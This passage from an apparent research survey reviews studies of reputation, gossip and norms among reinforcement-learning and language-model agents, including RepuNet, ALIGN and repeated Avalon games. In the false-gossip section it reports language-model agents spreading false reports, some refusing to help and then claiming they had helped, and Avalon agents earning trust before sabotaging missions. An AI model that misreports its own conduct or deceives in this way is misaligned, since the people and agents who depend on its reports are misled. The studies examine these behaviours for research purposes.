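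Gossip can restore agreement. In each round of gossip in the model, a randomly chosen agent adopts another agent's opinion. After T rounds in a population of Z agents, the share of disagreements that remains is e^(−T/Z). In a population of 100, that is 37% after 100 rounds and 5% after 300. In the stern-judging example above, two agents now agree with probability

1 − 2r(1 − r)e^(−T/Z)

With this formula, the share of good opinions rises back towards 1 once gossip removes more than half of the disagreements, which takes about 70 rounds.

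Gossip makes opinions more alike but not more accurate, because a false rumour about Agent 4 can spread just as a true one can. Under stern judging, though, a false opinion shared by everyone does less harm than one held by only half the population, because the agents agree on whom they may refuse to help.

### How language models judge

Language-model agents start with views about who deserves help, so it matters which of these rules their judgements resemble. Pires and colleagues tested 21 models on 43,200 prompts. Each prompt names a donor and a recipient, gives the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient (good or bad), and says whether the donor helped. The model then judges the donor "good" or "bad". The researchers varied the wording, the kind of help, and the names, which suggested different genders and regions. They described each model's assessment rule by how often it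 answered "good" for each of the four combinations of recipient reputation and donor action.

Some of the results, as percentages of "good" answers:

| Model | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0 | 96 | 14 | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 100 | 69 | Simple standing, loosely |
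| Gemma 2 27B | 96 | 0 | 46 | 1 | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2 | 27 | 83 | Stern judging |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 3 | 62 | 70 | None |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 85 | 100 | 84 | None; nearly everyone is good |

All the models except Llama 2 7B broadly agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad person. They differed mainly over refusing a bad person, where most fell somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing, except in the Llama and Gemma families. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Models from the same developer could also differ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved of refusing a bad person 62% of the time, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

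The researchers then put each language model's four numbers into their population model, as if everyone adopted that language model's opinions. Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation under shared reputations and almost none under private ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a moderate amount under both. GPT-4o produced less cooperation than its closeness to simple standing would suggest, because it approved of a fifth of the refusals to help good people, which lets defectors keep a good reputation. Llama 2 7B approved of nearly everyone and produced no cooperation at all.

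A single set of four numbers doesn't show how much the judgements vary. Changing only the names could shift the average judgement by almost 10%, and the situation had a larger effect. When the prompt described a specific need and spelled out the costs and benefits, models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad person than when the prompt was vague. Two agents that run on the same model might therefore judge the same refusal differently if they read different descriptions of it.

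Instructions also changed the models' rules, sometimes for the worse. The researchers told four of the models that their opinions could influence others and that the goal was to maximize cooperation. This moved the models towards image scoring, which is a sensible choice when opinions are private but a poor one when everybody shares them. Another instruction asked models to consider what would happen if everyone judged as they did. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B approved of helping a good person 2% of the time, down from 85%.

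These results are weak evidence about current language models, because the newest ones tested date from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 also often declined to judge, especially when the donor hadn't helped, so their scores cover only the cases they answered. More importantly, the language models only judged others' behaviour. The populations that cooperated or collapsed were mathematical models, which Pires and colleagues meant to represent people who take a language model's advice. An agent that approves of refusing to help defaulters might still help one when it has to act.

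### Learning reputation by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning agent has to discover both that a label such as "1" means something and that having this label is worth paying for.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents could do this when a central observer labelled them by stern judging. Ten agents used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of the value it expects from each action. Here the table had entries for helping and refusing partners labelled 1 or 0. After each encounter, the agent adjusted the relevant entry towards the reward it received plus the value it expected from its next encounter. It usually chose the action with the higher value, but one time in ten it picked at random.

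The agents mostly learned to refuse to cooperate with anyone. When the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, they cooperated barely more than under a rule that labels everyone bad. When it was ten times the cost, they cooperated about 40% of the time. Models in which agents copy successful strategies predict 70% to 75% cooperation when the benefit is only five times the cost.

One reason the agents fail to cooperate is that they behave erratically early in training, so a good label brings little or no extra help, while helping always lowers the helper's own payoff. The agents therefore learn to refuse before labels become useful. Once everyone refuses, a good label brings no help, so no agent can gain by being the first to help. Stern judging can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which everyone refuses.

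Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they replaced some learners with fixed agents that always help partners labelled good and refuse the rest. When these made up 20% of the population, the learners reliably cooperated and adopted the same rule. Second, they gave each learner a bonus based on how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because some learners helped partners labelled 1 and others helped partners labelled 0, and either habit can work if everyone shares it. With both remedies together, a population with 5% fixed agents reached at least 90% cooperation.

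The task became much harder when the agents had to assign the labels themselves. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent judged the two participants and received no reward for it. Without help, the learners again refused everyone. Even with fixed agents as half the population, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the bonus as well raised this to 80%, and about three quarters of the time the learners settled on image scoring, which labels helpers good and refusers bad. The learners did coordinate, but with a great deal of help from the fixed agents and the bonus.

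Later methods rely on their designers' assumptions in other ways. According to Lin and colleagues, a 2025 method by Ren and colleagues ties an agent's reward during training to its own reputation, which builds in the assumption that a good reputation is worth having. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) uses reputation to control how agents learn. Agents with low reputations rely mostly on their own experience, while those with high reputations give more weight to information from neighbours. This increased cooperation in the model without a direct reward for helping, but the designers still decided how reputation affects learning.

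### Following the gradient through other agents

Lin and colleagues traced an act to its later reward with a method called the reciprocity gradient, which adds no bonus to the payoff from the donation game. Donors can give any amount from 0 to 1, and after each donation the recipient issues its signal about the donor.

The learning signal is a gradient, which measures how much the agent's total reward would change if it changed its behaviour slightly. For the shortest route from a donation back to the donor, the gradient is:

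−c + b × (change in signal per unit donated) × (change in reputation per unit of signal) × (change in the next partner's donation per unit of reputation)

Suppose b = 10, c = 1, and the three changes are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75. Their product is 0.3, so the gradient is −1 + 10 × 0.3 = 2, and the agent learns to give more. If the next partner ignored reputations, the last factor would be 0, the gradient would be −1, and the agent would learn to give less. The full method adds up the effects along all such routes, including those that pass through several agents. It does the same for the signals the agent issues, which bring no direct reward but affect how others behave later.

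To calculate these factors, the agent needs to know how others would respond to small changes. It can't inspect their internal workings, so it learns models of them from the donations and signals it observes. It then replays recorded sequences of meetings with these models in place of the real agents, improves its own behaviour in the replay, and returns to the real game to collect more data.

In the main test, the learner met two fixed agents, one of which never gave anything. The other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were higher, so the learner had to earn a good reputation and issue signals that raised this agent's reputation. The learner reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark in this test, and in all 20 runs it learned to vary both its donations and its signals with the circumstances. The three standard methods treated everyone alike and still earned 69% to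 80% of the benchmark.

Other tests were less impressive. Against two agents that used stern judging, the learner needed a period of random play, and even then it found a rule that distinguished good partners from bad ones in only seven of ten runs. Without the random play, it rarely saw what happens to agents with bad reputations, so its models of the others were unreliable in those cases. It earned 93% to 95% of the benchmark in populations of up to 30 such agents, but helping everyone was already close to the best strategy in those larger groups. The paper reports 66% of the benchmark in one place and 96% in another for what appears to be the same test, in which the researchers trained only the signals.

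The most relevant test for indirect reciprocity let each agent donate only once to any other agent, so that reputation would be the only reason to help. In the two-opponent game, the learner's payoff fell from 99% of the benchmark to 79%. The learner still donated according to its partner's reputation, but it issued the same signal about every donor, so a population of only such learners would have no reputations to act on.

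## How language-model agents build reputations

Language-model agents can describe each other's conduct in words, so they don't have to discover that a signal can express praise or blame. If Agent 7 fails to repay Agent 2, Agent 2 can write that Agent 7 broke its promise, and other agents who read this can refuse to lend to Agent 7.

Language-model agents build reputations in three recent systems. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) describes RepuNet, whose agents rate each other after every encounter, gossip privately, and decide whom to deal with again. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* describes ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), whose agents post public messages about each other. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), agents play the deception game Avalon repeatedly and keep notes on each other.

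| | RepuNet | ALIGN | Repeated Avalon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Prisoner's dilemma, energy-saving programme, investment | Donation game and a two-way version; also investment and a market | Avalon |
| Models | GPT-4o mini in the main experiments | Eight, tested separately | GPT-5.1 |
| Agents | 20 | 9 in the donation game, 5 in the two-way version | 5 in the main series |
| Runs | Five per game | Five per model and condition | One series of 50 games |
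| Comparison | The same agents without ratings, gossip or both | The same agents without public messages | None for team selection |

### From an act to a description

In RepuNet, after an agent interacts with another, it writes a short assessment of the other agent, such as "James is too self-centered", and gives it a score between −1 and 1. If it already has an assessment of that agent, it revises it. It then decides whether to gossip about the encounter and with whom. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found unreliable, and updates its own assessment of the agent being discussed.

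Agents also decide whether to keep their links. A link from Agent 4 to Agent 7 means Agent 4 is willing to deal with Agent 7 again. Gossip can lead Agent 4 to cut that link but can't create a new one, because agents form links only with those they have met.

ALIGN gives each agent a gossip module and an action module. After a donor helps or refuses, the recipient's gossip module writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Other agents don't see the donation, so they depend on this message. When it is an agent's turn to donate, its action module reads the public messages and the agent's private memories, then decides whether to help. No two agents meet twice, which rules out direct reciprocity. With nine agents and 36 rounds, every pair meets once, and each agent decides whether to help only four times.

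In five-player Avalon, two players are secretly evil and know each other's identity. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission, the players discuss it and vote, and any evil player on the team can secretly sabotage the mission. The good side wins if three of the five missions succeed, unless the evil side can then identify Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role and prompted each agent to describe how every other player had behaved. The agents received these notes in later games, in which they kept their names but got new roles.

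### Cooperation with and without reputations

RepuNet's first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. In the second, agents decide whether to join an energy-saving programme that is inconvenient for them but helps the community. In the third, an investor hands money to a trustee, the money doubles, and the trustee either divides it as promised or keeps more. Ren and colleagues report these rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs:

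| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ratings made a large difference, and gossip added very little. The researchers write that cooperation fell below 20% without ratings, but their figures show that this happened only when they removed gossip as well. Twenty agents that keep meeting can learn most of what they need to know from their own encounters, so these results are better evidence for direct experience and choice of partners than for indirect reciprocity.

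It is also unclear how the ratings produced their effect. In RepuNet, each agent rates itself as well as others, and a good reputation is defined partly as an "inclination to help and cooperate". An agent that grades its own helpfulness after every encounter may become more helpful even if nobody else acts on the grade. The experiment removed self-ratings and ratings of others together, so it can't separate this effect from the fear of losing partners. Ren and colleagues also found that more cooperative agents had better reputations, but this is to be expected when agents are prompted to rate each other on cooperation. A more telling result is that agents with high ratings formed dense clusters and cut off those with low ratings, though the published snapshots come from one run per game.

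ALIGN is a stricter test of indirect reciprocity because a donor can't expect anything back from the agent it helps. A donor that helps loses 1, and the recipient gains 5. The table shows how often agents helped in the donation game, according to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, which classes the first four as reasoning models and the other four as chat models.

| Model | No gossip, no stated end | Gossip, no stated end | Gossip, known end |
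|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, in most cases from zero. For some models, cooperation varied widely between runs. Gemini's 60% rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so its groups must have cooperated far more in some runs than in others. This fits the theory, because universal refusal is also a stable outcome in this game. One Gemini agent refused to help, saying that with no history yet, it had no reason to expect a reward.

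In the two-way version, where both agents choose at the same time, several models cooperated less often. With gossip, DeepSeek's reasoning model still cooperated every time, but LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time and Gemini 23%.

Donors in the gossip condition received different instructions as well as different information. They were told that the recipient would publish a message about them and that future agents might act on it, and this warning alone could have made them more generous. A further test shows that agents did use the messages. When the researchers added a greedy agent that never helped anyone, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. None of them met it twice, so they must have learned about it from the log.

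When the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told agents that 1 was positive. Even then, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

### A known last round

In the prompts for the third column of the ALIGN table, the researchers told agents that the game would last exactly 36 rounds. For the first two columns, they told agents that it would continue indefinitely, but also stopped it after 36 rounds. The difference between the second and third columns therefore comes from what the researchers told agents about the game's length.

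A self-interested agent has no reason to help in round 36, because no later donor can reward it. If everyone expects refusals in round 36 whatever happens earlier, helping in round 35 can't earn a reward either. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so it rules out cooperation from the start, however good the gossip is.

Without a known end, helping can pay. Let γ be the value an agent places on a payoff one round later, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Suppose an agent alternates between donating and receiving, and that one refusal would end all help to it. If it always helps, its total payoff is

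−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

Refusing brings 0, so helping is better when γ > c/b. The same threshold applies to the chance of meeting again and the chance of knowing a reputation. Here c/b is 0.2, and the researchers set γ at 0.99. When they lowered γ, cooperation generally fell, especially among the reasoning models.

The reasoning models and two of the chat models followed this logic almost perfectly, but GPT-4o mini helped 96% of the time even in games with a known end. In the two-way version with a known end, gossip raised its cooperation from 23% to 84%, although the messages gave it no sound strategic reason to help. (The paper prints the same no-gossip figures for the donation game, where they don't fit the payoffs and are probably a copying error.) GPT-4o mini may have been responding to the praise in the log, or simply to the fact that others would judge it.

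ALIGN's reasoning agents refused to help when helping couldn't benefit them and often helped when it could. This complicates the claim that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative. The finding is less reassuring where interactions have a known end date, as many real arrangements do.

### Who gets picked for a mission

The most quoted result from the Avalon games is that players with good reputations got 46% more places on mission teams. The figure comes from a single series of 50 games with the same five agents. Ellawela measured reputation by counting words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the agents' notes from the first 20 games. Alice had 76 and Diana 63, while Bob had 42 and Eve 29. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana together got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 Bob and Eve got. Excluding the times leaders picked themselves, the gap was 38%.

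The calculation is right, but it is weak evidence that reputation caused the difference. All five agents ran on the same model, so they differed only in their names, seats and histories. If GPT-5.1 is biased toward teams that include Alice, that bias could explain both the praise and the team places. Ellawela also ran games without memory but doesn't report who got picked in them. Repeating the 50-game series with several groups would help separate these causes. Alice's name or seat would be the likelier cause if she were picked most often in every group, and the group's history would be likelier if the most-picked player changed each time.

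Ellawela found 105 references to earlier games in the agents' discussions. In game 3, for instance, Bob suggested sending Alice and Diana because both tended to play straightforwardly early on. In their notes, the agents described the same player differently depending on its role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he was good and never when he was evil. But they already knew Bob's role when they wrote those notes, so they may have been explaining his behaviour in hindsight.

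The only comparison of agents with and without memory covers 120 games of five to ten players. The evil side won 40 of 60 games when agents had memory and 48 of 60 when they didn't. Memory may have helped the good side, but a gap of eight games could easily be chance.

Reputation is also a less reliable guide in Avalon than in the donation game. An agent that has refused three donations will probably refuse a fourth, but an Avalon player who was good in the last game is no more likely to be good in this one. At best, the notes can help agents recognize how someone behaves when lying. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". If reputation did win Alice extra places, she probably got some of them when she was evil.

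### Altruists, patience and loaded words

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* criticizes RepuNet for including altruistic agents from the start, which leaves open whether self-interested agents alone could build a working reputation system. RepuNet did include altruistic agents. Ren and colleagues gave some agents selfish preferences and others prosocial ones, and the profiles they published for the energy programme and the investment game describe ten of each. Liam O'Connor, for example, "prioritizes his own comfort and convenience above all else", while Fatima Ali is always ready to make sacrifices for the community.

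The altruists can't explain the whole result, though. Without RepuNet, only 19% of agents joined the energy programme, or about four in 20, so most of the ten altruists must have stayed out. With RepuNet, 85% joined, or 17 in 20, which must have included at least seven of the ten selfish agents. The altruists may still have helped cooperation begin. The reinforcement-learning agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained did much better with some reliable cooperators among them, and RepuNet was not tested with selfish agents only.

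ALIGN shows that cooperation can begin without altruists, but its agents were prompted to be "far-sighted" and "rational" as well as self-interested, so they had a reason to think about their reputations from the first round. RepuNet's selfish agents were supposed to avoid inconvenience, which is a much less promising starting point for cooperation.

The objective that ALIGN gives agents doesn't prescribe cooperation or keeping track of reputations, as the paper stresses, but another part of the prompt invites recipients to track a donor's past behaviour and judge its trustworthiness. The prompts also call the two actions "cooperate" and "defect", which strongly hints to a language model which one deserves praise. Some versions explained how to find a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating at any point in the game, so an agent that used the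 term may have taken it from its prompt. The paper reports that this explanation helped some weaker models but was not the main cause of cooperation.

In both systems, the designers supplied the means of forming reputations, and the agents decided what to write about each other, whom to believe and whom to help. In ALIGN the agents also decided which acts to praise, though the names of the actions influenced that choice. The published counts of tones don't separate refusals to help good agents from refusals to help known defectors, so they don't show which assessment rule the agents followed.

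### False gossip

Some ALIGN agents sent false messages without being told to, either lying or making mistakes. After Jack refused to donate, a Gemini agent praised him for cooperating. In another game, a Qwen agent that had just received Jack's help told everyone that he had refused and urged them not to help him. These two models also had the lowest cooperation rates in the donation game with gossip, at 60% and 69%. False messages may partly explain this, but a model that misreports events may also misjudge its own interests.

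The theory behind ALIGN gives agents little protection against false reports. In the equilibrium that the researchers describe, recipients report honestly, but their payoffs would be the same if they lied. An agent with even a small reason to lie, such as a friend to protect, would therefore do so.

One experiment included two attackers that never helped, praised each other, and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. An agent can check some messages against its own experience. If one attacker has just refused to help Agent 4, Agent 4 knows that the other attacker's praise is false and can discount both attackers' accusations. An agent that hasn't met either attacker has less evidence for judging their messages. When donors could also publish reports about themselves, strong reasoning models mostly stayed honest, while some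 weaker ones refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which ultimately lowered their own payoffs.

RepuNet's listeners rate the credibility of gossip, but the main experiments included no deliberate liars, so they don't show how well these ratings work. Agents also seldom warned each other. About 90% of the gossip in the energy programme was positive, whereas Ren and colleagues say human gossip is more often negative. This may be another reason removing gossip made so little difference.

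In the game Avalon, an agent can mislead others without anyone spreading false gossip. An evil player can let the first missions succeed to earn the others' trust, then sabotage a later one. Ellawela found this tactic in 9 of 12 games in which the model reasoned at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort. The samples are small, and the prompt told evil players to deceive while appearing trustworthy. But the tactic would work against any reputation system, because the good reports about such an agent are true until it turns on the others.

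### New names and second chances

In all three studies, agents keep their names. Many online systems let users open new accounts, which an agent can use to escape a bad reputation. ALIGN's results suggest that such an agent would do well. DeepSeek's reasoning agents helped every time, including in early rounds when nobody had a record, so they would presumably also help a newcomer.

In a fully cooperative group, each ALIGN agent donates four times and receives four times, earning 4 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 16. An agent that never helped and took a new name after each refusal would earn 4 × 5 = 20. The group could protect itself by helping only agents with at least one good report. The agent would then have to donate once under each new name before receiving anything, losing 1 each time, as honest agents do when they donate. But if everyone followed that rule from the first round, nobody would have a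 good report, so nobody would help. The group would need another way to start, such as a few trusted members or a fee for joining.

Forgiveness poses a related problem. Agents that forgive an unreformed defector can be exploited again, but if they never forgive, a single false report can exclude an honest agent for good. ALIGN's equilibrium proof uses a strategy in which donors refuse a reported defector forever. With the same payoffs, withholding help once and then forgiving would also make refusal unprofitable, as long as more than a fifth of refusals lead to a missed donation, because an agent saves 1 by refusing and loses 5 by missing a donation.

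None of the studies tests forgiveness directly. The Qwen agent that falsely accused Jack advised others to refuse him only until he showed he was willing to reciprocate. In RepuNet, an agent can improve its rating by behaving better in its next encounter, but each link it loses leaves it with fewer chances to do so.

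## How reinforcement-learning agents learn norms from sanctions

An agent that refuses to help a defaulter saves the time or resources it would have used to help, but most other sanctions take time or resources to impose. If Agent 4 wants to fine Agent 7 for hoarding, for example, it has to find and confront Agent 7 during time it could have spent earning credits.

Suppose a fine costs the agent that imposes it 1 credit and prevents hoarding that would have cost the ten agents 3 credits in total. The group gains 2 credits, but if Agent 4 imposes the fine, its share of the benefit is only 0.3 credits, so it ends up 0.7 worse off. Every agent would therefore rather have another agent impose the fine. The group could also fine agents that let hoarders off, but those fines would cost whoever imposed them too.

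A reinforcement-learning agent that is fined observes only a drop in reward. The cause could be the berry it just ate, the place where it stood or the agent it approached. Other agents punish irregularly and sometimes by mistake, so it needs many examples to find the pattern. The punishers are also learning, so the pattern may change.

### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier that predicts what the group will punish, and rewarded the agent for punishing accordingly. They tested these agents in two worlds from Melting Pot. In one, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster as its share of all the berries increases, so the group does best if it plants only one colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as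 much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. The agents therefore have to settle on a colour and keep each other from eating without planting.

An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can usually recognize a free-rider on sight. Each agent can fire a short-range beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 time steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts costs the target 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Agents also have a selfish reason to fire, since a frozen rival can't reach a berry first.

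The agents learn as follows:

1. Whenever one agent has another in range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives all of these records.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on the records. For a situation c, the classifier gives a probability Ψ(c) that an agent would fire. If z is 1 when the agent fired and 0 when it didn't, training minimizes the average of −z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)).
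3. When an agent fires, it receives a bonus α if its own classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more. Otherwise it loses β, which was twice as large as α in the main experiments. Holding fire brings neither.
4. The agent adjusts its policy to maximize the expected sum of γᵗ × (reward + bonus) over all time steps t, where γ discounts later payoffs.

The formula in step 2 penalizes confident mistakes. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8, the error is 0.22 when the agent fires and 1.61 when it holds fire.

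The setup doesn't specify which colour to plant or whom to punish, and at first the agents plant and fire at random. If they happen to hit grey agents slightly more often, the classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus rewards agents for repeating it, so the pattern is stronger in the next records. Agents can then plant to avoid being hit.

For comparison, Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents with the same learning algorithm but without the classifier and bonus. They ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times, using a version of Clean Up in which agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean. With the classifier and bonus, one colour made up more than half of all berries on average. Groups in both worlds also earned more, even after subtracting the penalties from hits and excluding the bonus. These agents fired about as often as the comparison agents in Allelopathic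 Harvest and more often in Clean Up, so the gains must have come from a change in whom they hit. They were more likely to hit agents that departed from the group's choice.

This is good evidence that a shared pattern of punishment can develop from noise, but it doesn't explain why an agent would punish others when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The designers supply that incentive through the bonus. They also assume that every agent can see all the sanctions. When each classifier learned only from sanctions its own agent had observed, groups still did better than those without the module, but worse than those with public records.

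Another weakness of the classifier is that once agents stop doing something forbidden, the records no longer contain examples of it. Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers after 50 million steps, early in a training run of several hundred million. When they let the classifiers keep learning, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell, and they couldn't establish why. The classifiers may have forgotten what to punish, or they may have learned from accidental punishments of cooperative agents. Freezing avoids the problem, but a frozen classifier can't learn about later changes in what the group punishes.

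Groups can also settle on a bad norm. No agent in Allelopathic Harvest prefers blue berries, but some groups ended up planting mostly blue. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and punish those that don't plant, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved. An agent that then switches to red risks a penalty, although everyone would be at least as well off with red.

### Practice at punishing

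Agents in Allelopathic Harvest have to learn what the norm is while also learning how to enforce it. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the norm in advance to study enforcement and compliance on their own.

Eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, forage for berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, further berries earn it only 1 point each. By then it has eaten many other berries, so learning which one lowered its rewards is difficult. Its learning algorithm also discounts later payoffs by 1% per step, so a loss 100 steps away counts only 37% as much as an immediate one (0.99¹⁰⁰).

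A taboo can make the penalty come sooner. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the others see it change colour, though it can't see this itself. Another agent can then hit it with a beam, which transfers 35 points from it to the punisher. Using the beam takes 20 points, so the punisher gains 15 overall.

| | Punisher | Agent hit | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
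| Hitting a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule". They trained 15 separate populations in each of the two conditions with taboos.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only in groups with one or two taboos, and these groups eventually earned more than groups without any, even counting the reward lost to punishment. Groups with the pointless extra taboo did best for part of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages and found this advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, but only the fourth and fifth remain significant after a correction for testing ten stages.

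The likely explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. The agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, which only loses points. Then they got better at catching marked ones, and only after that did they start eating fewer taboo berries. Agents can't learn to avoid a taboo berry until others reliably punish them for eating it. With two taboo berries in the world, agents meet more violators to chase and hit. This skill is the same for both taboos, whereas an agent has to learn to avoid each berry separately.

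Köster and colleagues tested this by taking agents out of their groups at various points in training. They put each agent in a room with only one object, such as a berry or a marked agent, and measured how soon it acted, without letting it learn. Agents from groups with two taboos were quicker to hit a marked agent and slower to eat the poisonous berry. Testing agents outside their groups matters because an agent in a full group may avoid a berry only in response to what its neighbours are doing at the time.

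A second check is less convincing. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance in a sample of 15.

The extra taboo leads to many punishments that prevent no harm, and each correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points. Early in training, groups with two taboos also ate more taboo berries than groups with one. The extra taboo helped only while the agents were still learning, so a group that already enforces its rules well would probably gain little from another pointless rule. If the benefit comes from practice, other sources of practice might work as well.

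In this experiment, the environment sets the taboos rather than the group, and it gives agents a large reward for punishing violators. The useful taboo and the pointless one look the same to the agents. They would have had the same reason to enforce a taboo on a harmless berry if it had been the only one.

### Inferring rules from what others do

In both experiments, agents needed many millions of steps of trial and error. An agent that starts with a list of possible rules can learn much faster by checking which of them fit the behaviour it sees. Suppose a new agent, Agent 11, arrives at the store of credits and wonders whether there is a rule against taking more than five at a time. It thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the rule exists. It then watches three agents each take five or fewer. If the rule exists, each would do so with probability 0.95. If it doesn't, each would do so with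 probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the rule exists is

(0.1 × 0.95³) / (0.1 × 0.95³ + 0.9 × 0.5³) = 0.0857 / (0.0857 + 0.1125) = 0.43

Three acts of compliance have raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.43. Agent 11 would need nine in total for the probability to exceed 0.95. A violation counts for much more than an act of compliance. If the fourth agent takes eight credits, the probability drops to 0.07.

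The result depends heavily on what agents would do without the rule. If few of them ever need more than five credits, they might stay within the limit 90% of the time anyway. In that case, the same three observations raise the probability only to 0.12, and Agent 11 would need 96 observations to get above 0.95. Seeing no violation is therefore weak evidence of a norm unless agents had some reason to violate it.

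Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason in this way. Their agents are planners rather than reinforcement-learning agents, because they start with a model of how the world works and a list of 68 candidate norms. The candidates include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river soon after it becomes more than 30% polluted. For each candidate, an agent uses planning to predict what the others would do if they wanted apples but also obeyed that norm, and compares the prediction with what they actually do. It assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes.

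In the main test, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps. It gave the lowest probability, 0.4 on average, to a farmer's obligation to pay its cleaner in apples. The farmers had trouble catching up with the cleaners, so the learner often inferred that there was no such obligation.

The learner also believed in many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had found 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, or about four of 13. More observation made this worse, since the share had been 47% a quarter of the way through. In some runs, the learner concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty and so nobody had moved under those conditions. The learner also judged each candidate norm separately, so evidence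 for one could count again for another that overlapped with it.

Oldenburg and Tan then tested whether norms could outlast the agents that held them. They simulated six agents with limited lifespans. Three knew the norms at the start, and when an agent died, a newcomer with no firm beliefs replaced it. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. All the agents practised the prohibition, whereas each obligation applied to only one role, which two agents held at a time, so a newcomer had only one agent to learn it from. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and this often made them abandon an obligation before fulfilling it.

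Shared norms also formed in groups that started with none. An agent that partly believed a norm existed would sometimes follow it, others would take this as evidence that the norm existed, and belief in it spread. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. Agents didn't have to punish one another, because the designers had given each one an internal penalty for breaking any norm it believed in. But this penalty made useless norms as binding as useful ones, and the agents could not consider whether a norm was worth keeping.

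### Norms that need no enforcer

Each of these designs gives agents an extra motive to enforce or obey norms. Some norms don't need one, because an agent that expects others to comply does best by complying too. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) works out when this holds, building on a 2019 theory by Morsky and Akçay. In this theory, a norm prescribes both an action and an expectation of how others will act, and the norm is rational if the action is the best response to the expectation.

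Puelma Touzel's example is two cars approaching a crossing. Suppose each car's payoffs are:

| | Other car stops | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | 3 | 1 |
| Car goes | 4 | 0 |

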